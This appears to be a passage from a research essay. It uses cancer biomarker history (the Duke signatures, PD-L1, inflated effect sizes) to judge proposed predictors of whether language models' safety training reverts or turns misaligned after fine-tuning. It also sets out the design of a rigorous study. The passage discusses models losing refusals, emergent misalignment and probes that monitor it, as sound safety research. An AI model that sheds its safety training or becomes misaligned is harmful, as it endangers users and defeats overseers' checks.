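By then Duke was running three trials in which the signatures helped choose chemotherapy for patients with lung or breast cancer, and these had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010. One trial used the pemetrexed signature, although Potti had written in a grant application in March 2008 that this was probably "a little bit premature". According to the Institute of Medicine, Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the work. The statisticians judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", even though they could not find a description detailed enough to repeat it. Baggerly had meanwhile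 sent Duke evidence that all the validation samples in newly posted data carried the wrong labels. Duke's leaders did not pass this on to the statisticians because they thought it might bias the review. The trials restarted in early 2010, stopped again that July and never resumed.

Some of these mistakes are easy to make by accident in a spreadsheet, but others are harder to explain that way. The drug-sensitivity measurements that the Duke team gave the National Cancer Institute for the cisplatin test differed from the original records. The test predicted the incorrect values but had no association with the correct ones. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by including false data in publications and other research documents. Potti neither admitted nor denied this.

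Overfitting can happen without mistakes or dishonesty, and a test on new samples will usually expose it. That check failed at Duke because the validation data were wrong. Baggerly and Coombes found the clerical errors by rebuilding the results from public data and code. Someone found the discrepancy in the cisplatin data only when they compared the files with the original measurements.

The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers fix every step of a test's calculation and then confirm the test on independent samples, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes. They should also release the data and code, and a certified clinical laboratory should validate the test before doctors use it to choose treatments. If the researchers then change the test, it has to be validated again. The Duke tests did not meet this standard. In one paper, for example, the cut-off differed between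 breast and ovarian tumours, so the researchers can't have fixed it in advance.

A test based on many genes can meet most of these conditions. Oncotype DX measures 21 genes to estimate how likely breast cancer is to return. Its developers chose the genes from 250 candidates using samples from 447 patients, and fixed their methods in a protocol signed in August 2003. They then measured samples from 668 other patients without knowing the outcomes. Cancer returned significantly less often in patients with low scores. A second large study supported the test, but a study of 149 patients who had received no drug treatment after surgery found no association between score and recurrence.

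### PD-L1 and its many cut-offs

PD-L1, a protein on some tumour cells, can switch off immune cells that would otherwise attack the tumour. Drugs called immune checkpoint inhibitors can block this signal, so tumours with more PD-L1 should respond better to them. This reasoning is about as direct as it is for EGFR, but PD-L1 predicts response much less consistently.

Davis and Patel (2019), in *The role of PD-L1 expression as a predictive biomarker*, examined the studies behind all 45 FDA approvals of these drugs between 2011 and April 2019. PD-L1 predicted benefit in 28.9% of the approvals and failed to in 53.3%. The studies behind the other 17.8% did not test it. Davis and Patel think these figures overstate the marker's value, because their analysis included only trials that led to an approval.

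Their definition of "predictive" was also generous, because it included studies in which every patient took the same drug. PD-L1 may have been only prognostic in some of them. The FDA had tied nine approvals to a PD-L1 test, and five were based on studies without a comparison group.

In one of those five, researchers used 182 patients with lung cancer to develop a cut-off for the drug pembrolizumab of PD-L1 on at least half of the tumour cells. They then tested it on 313 others. Of the patients who met the cut-off, 45.2% responded, compared with 16.5% of those with PD-L1 on 1% to 49% of their tumour cells and 10.7% of those with less. The cut-off predicted response in new patients, but a doctor who treated only those who met it would withhold the drug from some who would respond.

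"PD-L1 positive" can mean different things. For lung cancer, the approved test counts tumour cells with PD-L1. For one type of breast cancer, it counts immune cells in the tumour with PD-L1, and for cervical cancer, it counts both. If a tumour's own cells have no PD-L1 but many immune cells inside it do, the tumour is negative by the lung cancer method and positive by the breast cancer one. Cut-offs also range from 1% to 50%, and tests for different drugs use different antibodies to detect the protein. Even a standardized test could give inconsistent results, because PD-L1 varies from one part of a tumour to another and can change after treatment.

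The FDA has approved these drugs for many more uses since 2019. *Precision Medicine in Oncology* counts 77 across 19 types of cancer, but still relies on Davis and Patel's survey to judge how often PD-L1 predicts response. Doctors continue to use the marker because it is somewhat informative, especially in lung cancer.

### How highly cited effects shrink

Many markers look stronger in the study that made them famous than in later research. *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers* (Ioannidis and Panagiotou, 2011) examined 35 links between a marker and a medical outcome, each from a study with more than 400 citations. It compared the relative risk in each of these studies (roughly, how many times more common the outcome is in people with the marker) with the relative risks from the largest study of the same link and from a meta-analysis, which pools many studies.

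The famous study reported a stronger effect than the largest study in 30 of the 35 cases, and it reported a stronger effect than the meta-analysis in 29. In three cases the famous study was itself the largest. Only 15 of the links were statistically significant in the largest studies, and only seven of those had a relative risk above 1.37. The table gives some examples.

| Marker and outcome | Highly cited study | Largest study | Meta-analysis |
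|---|---|---|---|
| High homocysteine and vascular disease | 27.7 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| BRCA1 mutation and colon cancer | 4.11 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| PPARG gene variant and type 2 diabetes | 4.55 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Prothrombin gene variant and blood clots in veins | 2.76 | 3.45 | 3.17 |
| CYP2C9 gene variant and severe bleeding on warfarin | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.26 |

The homocysteine study had only 150 participants, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 3.2 to 240. Selecting extreme results from small studies probably inflated many of the highly cited estimates, as it did with EEG markers. The corrections got far less attention. The highly cited studies had a median of 645 citations, while the largest studies had a median of 79, excluding the three that were also highly cited studies.

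Most of the 35 markers concern the risk of getting a disease, so the survey is only indirect evidence about markers of response to treatment. Two markers did involve a drug, and both held up fairly well. One is the CYP2C9 variant in the table. The other is a set of hepatitis C virus mutations linked to a better response to interferon, for which the relative risk fell from 7.94 in the famous study to 5.53 in the meta-analysis. But the largest studies of these two markers had only 180 and 84 patients, and most of the other markers' effects shrank when they were tested in much larger studies.

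## What a convincing test would need

No predictor for language models has evidence as strong as that for the KRAS and EGFR tests. The table lists the main predictors, the number of models each was tested on, and the baseline each beat.

| Predictor | Question | When researchers measure it | Models | Baseline it beat | Have others tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Fragility Score (Lee and colleagues) | Which model will revert? | Before later fine-tuning | 7, from 4 families | None reported | No |
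| VISAGE (Peng and colleagues) | Which model will revert? | Before later fine-tuning | 2, from 1 family | None reported | No, though others use it |
| Persona vectors (Chen and colleagues) | Which training data will do harm? | Before later fine-tuning | 2, from 2 families, in Kowal and colleagues' test | Often matched influence functions, and ran faster | Yes, with some success |
| Risk score (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Which training data will do harm? | Before the main training run | 3, from 2 families | A safety reward model, narrowly | No |
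| Overlap Score (Springer and colleagues) | Which training data will do harm? | After later fine-tuning | 2, from 2 families | None reported | No |
| Feature forecast (Bhalla and colleagues) | What will preference data change? | Before preference training | 1 for the main forecast | None reported | No |
| Distance from the training data (Li and colleagues) | On which prompts will harm appear? | Before harmful training | 6, of which 4 are Qwen models | None reported | No |
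| Similarity to the training examples (Kwon and colleagues) | Which prompts will bring harm back? | After harmful training | 2, from 1 family | Similarity of the texts | No |
| Toxic persona feature (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI) | Is the model becoming misaligned? | After training | 1 | A general misalignment test, when few examples were bad | Only similar features in other models |
| Seven trait directions (*Trait-space Monitoring*) | When does misalignment begin? | During training | 4 | A single persona vector and two other signals | No |
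| Rotation of a small adapter (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) | When does misalignment begin? | During training | 1 in the retest | None reported | Yes, and it did not track behaviour |
| Separation of harmful and harmless content (*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*) | Has someone removed the safety training? | After the modification | 14, from 4 families | Not clearly better than coin flips | No |
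| Mean PCA distance (Xu and colleagues) | Will forgotten knowledge return? | Before relearning | 1 in the main experiments | None, since accuracy did as well | No |

Persona vectors have attracted the most outside work, but much of it does not test forecasts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the vectors from a second open model, Apertus-8B, and used them to steer its behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used them to audit two models, and left open whether the findings would hold in other models or after fine-tuning.

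### Why not train a copy and look?

To find out whether training on customer-service transcripts will undo a model's refusals, a developer can copy the model, train the copy on the transcripts, and send it a hundred harmful requests. This measures the outcome itself, so it reflects the dataset, the learning rate and everything else that a score computed beforehand leaves out. It also requires no theory about how the network stores its safety training. Doctors need markers partly because they cannot try a drug on a patient and then start again with the same patient.

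A trial can also take little computation. Lee and colleagues' score requires running 1,000 prompts through both the released model and its base model, which is 40,000 tokens if prompts average 20 tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so training a copy on 100 examples of 100 tokens each takes about as much as reading 30,000 tokens. Generating 50 answers of 200 tokens adds another 10,000, so the trial also totals 40,000. These lengths are illustrative, but they show that an internal measurement doesn't always take less computation than a trial. The AMS scanner, however, takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, while sending the model 20 harmful requests takes two or three minutes.

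One reply is that the costs multiply. A developer testing five safety methods against ten kinds of later training data, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning and three random seeds, needs 300 runs per model. Even one full fine-tuning run on a very large model is expensive. But a score saves this money only if it can replace most of those runs, and nobody has shown that any score can.

A trial fine-tuning run also covers only the training that the developer tried. Someone who had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics would have concluded that its refusals would hold, and then lost many of them when fine-tuning it on everyday instructions. A fragility score computed from the model alone doesn't account for the later data either.

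Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, suggest a way to include the fine-tuning data without training on them. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who predicted misalignment on single prompts.) They put worked solutions from a mathematics dataset into the prompt and recorded which sparse autoencoder features changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 features that changed most were also among the 100 that changed most in real fine-tuning. They then measured how strongly such features responded to exam questions in other subjects. The strength of the response predicted how much fine-tuning would change the model's performance in each subject, with a correlation above 0.7 in each of three models.

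The study concerned abilities, not refusals, and its score predicts the size of a change more than its direction. But the same approach could give a separate safety forecast for each dataset. It also suggests a simpler test that needs no access to activations. Researchers could put examples from the later training data in the prompt, add a harmful request, and check whether the model still refuses.

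Prediction would be most useful to developers who release a model's weights, because other people will later train the model on data the developers never see, and the developers cannot take the weights back. Springer and colleagues give this as a reason to develop diagnostics that work in advance. Still, a developer could train copies of the model on a dozen common kinds of data before release to see whether its safety fine-tuning holds. An internal measurement would be worth adding if it improved predictions about other kinds of training, so a good study has to test whether it does.

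### Ten models can be two cases

Many open models descend from the same few pretrained networks, so they are less independent than patients in a trial, who are mostly unrelated. Of the 14 models used to test AMS, nine are versions of Llama.

Related models also resemble one another internally. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognize unsafe requests in four pretrained models, then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in these later models, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt collection used for training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent one. If a marker gives similar readings in such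 closely related models, the agreement adds little evidence that it works.

A rough formula shows how much information related models provide:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ measures how alike family members are. For a correlation between a score and an outcome, ρ is roughly the similarity in score multiplied by the similarity in outcome. If ten models are split evenly between two families and both similarities are 0.7, ρ is about 0.5 and the ten models count as about three independent ones. If family members are identical, ρ is 1 and the ten models count as only two.

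The number of independent models needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The 2.8 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. A correlation of 0.5 needs about 29 independent models, and one of 0.3 needs about 85. With seven, as in *Skin-Deep*, the correlation would have to be about 0.89, even if all seven were unrelated.

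Random variation between training runs raises the number of models a test needs. Suppose 70% of the variation in outcomes reflects real differences between models and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.42, and detecting it would take 43 models. Averaging three runs per model reduces this to 34, so extra runs can partly replace extra models, which are harder to find. Domingues and colleagues covered eight models and thirteen datasets but ran each combination once, and warn that their error estimates leave out the variation between runs.

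Testing across independent model families raises another problem because a marker may not mean the same thing in each. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from four families. They aligned each pair of models by running 600 neutral sentences through both and finding the rotation that best matched the activations. On three tasks about the prompt itself, such as whether a request is harmful, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their accuracy above chance. They did worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, partly because models often react differently to the same prompt. On that task, the AUROC for one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Reversion is also a model behavior rather than a property of the prompt, so researchers can't assume that a marker found in Llama will work in Gemma.

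Alpman and Altun's six models form 30 ordered pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in ten of them. Alpman and Altun therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole models, and repeated the analysis with each family left out in turn. A study of reversion should do both. Tsatsos had a similar problem with prompts. Any two of the eight test rounds shared most of their training data, which made the intervals too narrow, so Tsatsos relies instead on agreement across the four families and the independent prompts.

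### When most models revert

Accuracy figures can also mislead if safety training rarely lasts. Suppose a marker had the pooled accuracy of the EEG studies (a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.68) and one model in seven kept its refusals. The table shows the expected results for 700 models.

| Forecast | Models that hold | Models that revert | Forecasts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
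| Will hold | 72 | 192 | 27% |
| Will revert | 28 | 408 | 94% |

A developer who released every model with a "will hold" forecast would be wrong almost three times out of four. The forecast is still informative, since a model that receives it has a 27% chance of holding, compared with 14% for models overall. But for 80% of "will hold" forecasts to be correct, the marker would need 97% specificity at the same sensitivity. If half of all models held, the original marker would be right 69% of the time, so testing it on a balanced set would make it look much more useful than it is.

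Research on probes often uses balanced test sets, which can make a probe's alarms look more reliable than they would be when misaligned answers are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with as few as one to ten positive examples, to prepare for a future shortage of examples of misaligned behaviour. Their test sets were half positive and half negative, which is fair for comparing training methods, as they aimed to do. For example, if a probe catches half of all misaligned answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 98% of its alarms are correct on a balanced test. If one answer in a thousand is misaligned, fewer than 5% of its alarms are correct.

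The proportion of models that revert depends on the later training. A study should therefore report its results, including how often models reverted, separately for each kind of later training, so that readers can work out how useful a forecast would be in their own case.

### A study from start to finish

The study would begin with pretrained models, because a measurement meant to guide the choice of safety method must come before that choice. It might realistically include a dozen unrelated model families. With that many, it would have 80% power only for correlations of about 0.73 or more, so it could easily miss a moderately strong marker. Researchers could add cases by pretraining small models on different data, although the results may not apply to large models.

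The team would next compute the marker and publish its exact procedure, cut-off and predictions. Across their checks, Lee and colleagues tried eight values of α, two prompt formats, three ways of choosing tokens and four ways of weighting layers, which could be combined into 192 versions of one score. If researchers see the outcomes before choosing a version, one of the 192 is likely to fit by luck. Lee and colleagues sensibly chose α by how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts, not by how the retrained models behaved.

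Alpman and Altun's results favour measurements with little to adjust. A direction joining the averages of two groups transferred better than a probe tuned for accuracy on its original model, with AUROCs of 0.97 versus 0.91 for recognizing unsafe requests and 0.78 versus 0.70 for a mathematics task. Alpman and Altun also wrote down their hypotheses and decision rules in advance, so they had to report when a prediction failed. They had expected probes that relied on directions not covered by the 600 sentences to transfer badly, but the correlation across their four main tasks was 0.01.

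Researchers would then train several copies of each pretrained model, each with a different safety method. One copy might be trained on a few stock refusals, another on varied full-length refusals, and a third on preference data. Huang and colleagues have already done part of this by comparing four kinds of safety data, but they covered only two models, far too few to test whether a measurement of the pretrained model predicts which safety data will have lasting effects.

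Before the later fine-tuning, all the copies should refuse harmful requests about equally often and still answer harmless ones. Otherwise, differences at the end could reflect differences at the start. A control copy with the developer's own safety training would be useful because extra safety training doesn't always help. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the compliance of an ordinary Llama chat model to 75.4%, compared with 85.7% for the copy that had received 256 extra safety examples. Before the later fine-tuning, the team would also compute any score that needs a safety-trained model, such as the Geometric Fragility Score, and publish the resulting predictions.

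The later fine-tuning would use four datasets: everyday instructions, mathematics, a narrow set of similar requests, and one kept secret until the predictions are published. The secret dataset is included because developers who release a model's weights don't know what data others will train it on. A small pilot with other models would set the amount of training so that some copies revert and others don't. Where the team compares two datasets, it should match the length of the answers, since Rao and colleagues found that length could produce what looked like an effect of good advice. Twelve pretrained models, three safety methods, four datasets and three seeds would require 432 runs, about three times as many as Cao and colleagues carried out. Some runs should use full fine-tuning, but the test would still cover only twelve model families.

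Whoever grades the results should not know a model's score or its safety method, so the team should remove model names from the answers. A language model can do most of the grading, but people still write its instructions, choose the cut-off for a harmful answer and decide whether to discard a failed run. They should settle these questions in the plan before seeing any results, including how to count a model that produces only nonsense after retraining. People should also check a random sample of the grading. Test requests should include long conversations, because *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's probes performed poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

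Finally, the team would compare the marker with simpler ways of making the same forecast:

- **Behaviour before later fine-tuning.** This includes how often the model refuses and how much probability it assigns to refusing.
- **Model size.** *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a correlation of 0.67 between size and emergent misalignment in a study of 12 open models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship in eight. Even if the 12 models were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.90.
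- **The text of the training data.** A reward model or a language-model judge can rate it without access to the network.
- **A short trial.** The team trains a copy on a few dozen standard examples and uses its harmful-compliance rate to predict the effects of all the other datasets.

A convincing test would check whether adding the marker to these baselines improves predictions for families not used to fit them. Work on probes shows why the baselines matter. Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on prompts designed to make wording misleading. On the independent prompts, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Alpman and Altun compared their transferred probes with new ones trained on a few labelled prompts in the target model. Matching the transferred probe took four labels or fewer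 for unsafe requests and 57 for the mathematics task. If a short trial likewise predicts reversion as well as an internal score does, developers have little reason to compute the score.

### Finding a predictive marker

Because every safety method starts from the same pretrained models, this design can show whether a marker helps to choose between them. In the formula f(X, T) = h(X) + z(X) · T, the prognostic part h(X) is the same for both copies of a model. Subtracting one copy's outcome from the other's removes it:

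f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) = z(X)

The team would calculate this difference for each pretrained model and plot it against the marker. If the marker is purely prognostic, the points scatter around a horizontal line. A slope means the marker is predictive, at least when the difference is measured in percentage points. The example below uses invented harmful-compliance rates.

| Pretrained model | Marker | After method A | After method B | B minus A |
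|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 35% | 40% | +5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 45% | 38% | −7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 60% | 40% | −20 |

The last column shows that A works better for models with low scores and B for models with high scores, which a study of only one method would not reveal. The average compliance rate is 40% if A is used for every model and 38% if B is. Choosing the method by the marker lowers it to 33%, about five percentage points below the rate for B alone.

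That gain has to be large enough to distinguish from random variation between runs. If a single run is typically off by 5 points, the difference between two single runs is typically off by about 7. Averaging three runs for each method reduces this to about 4, which would make the sign of the difference fairly clear for models 1 and 4 but leave it in doubt for models 2 and 3. The team should therefore choose the cut-off in some families and measure the gain in others. Otherwise, a cut-off fitted to noise will appear to improve the choice.

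The slope may also differ between kinds of later training. Method A might last longer under training on mathematics and method B under training on everyday instructions, regardless of their marker values. In that case, a developer who knows the later data should use it to choose the method. A marker would be most useful if it predicted which method lasts longer under all four kinds of training, including the one the team kept hidden.

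### Reporting the result

Medicine has a reporting checklist for studies that develop or validate prediction models. The TRIPOD statement, published in 2015, lists 22 items that such a study should report. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons et al., 2024) updated it to cover machine learning. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* planned a companion tool, PROBAST-AI, for judging the risk that a study's methods biased its results.

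*Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* explains that cancer studies often leave out essential information, which prevents other researchers from testing their models independently. Baggerly and Coombes had to reconstruct an incompletely described analysis before they could expose the errors in the Duke signatures.

Research on language models could adopt most of the checklist with few changes. Besides the usual details of data and methods, a report should give the exact version and ancestry of every model, the prompt format, the layer and token used for each measurement, every version of the score the team tried, and the result of every run, including failed ones. Small omissions can make a score impossible to reuse. For example, Lee and colleagues' formula sums over layers, but their published scores look like averages. A sum would give a 64-layer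 model about twice the total weight of a 32-layer one, so anyone applying a fixed cut-off to a new model has to know which one the scores use. Lee and colleagues have released their code, so another group could check this, compute the score for models that *Skin-Deep* did not retrain, and publish the predictions before retraining those models.
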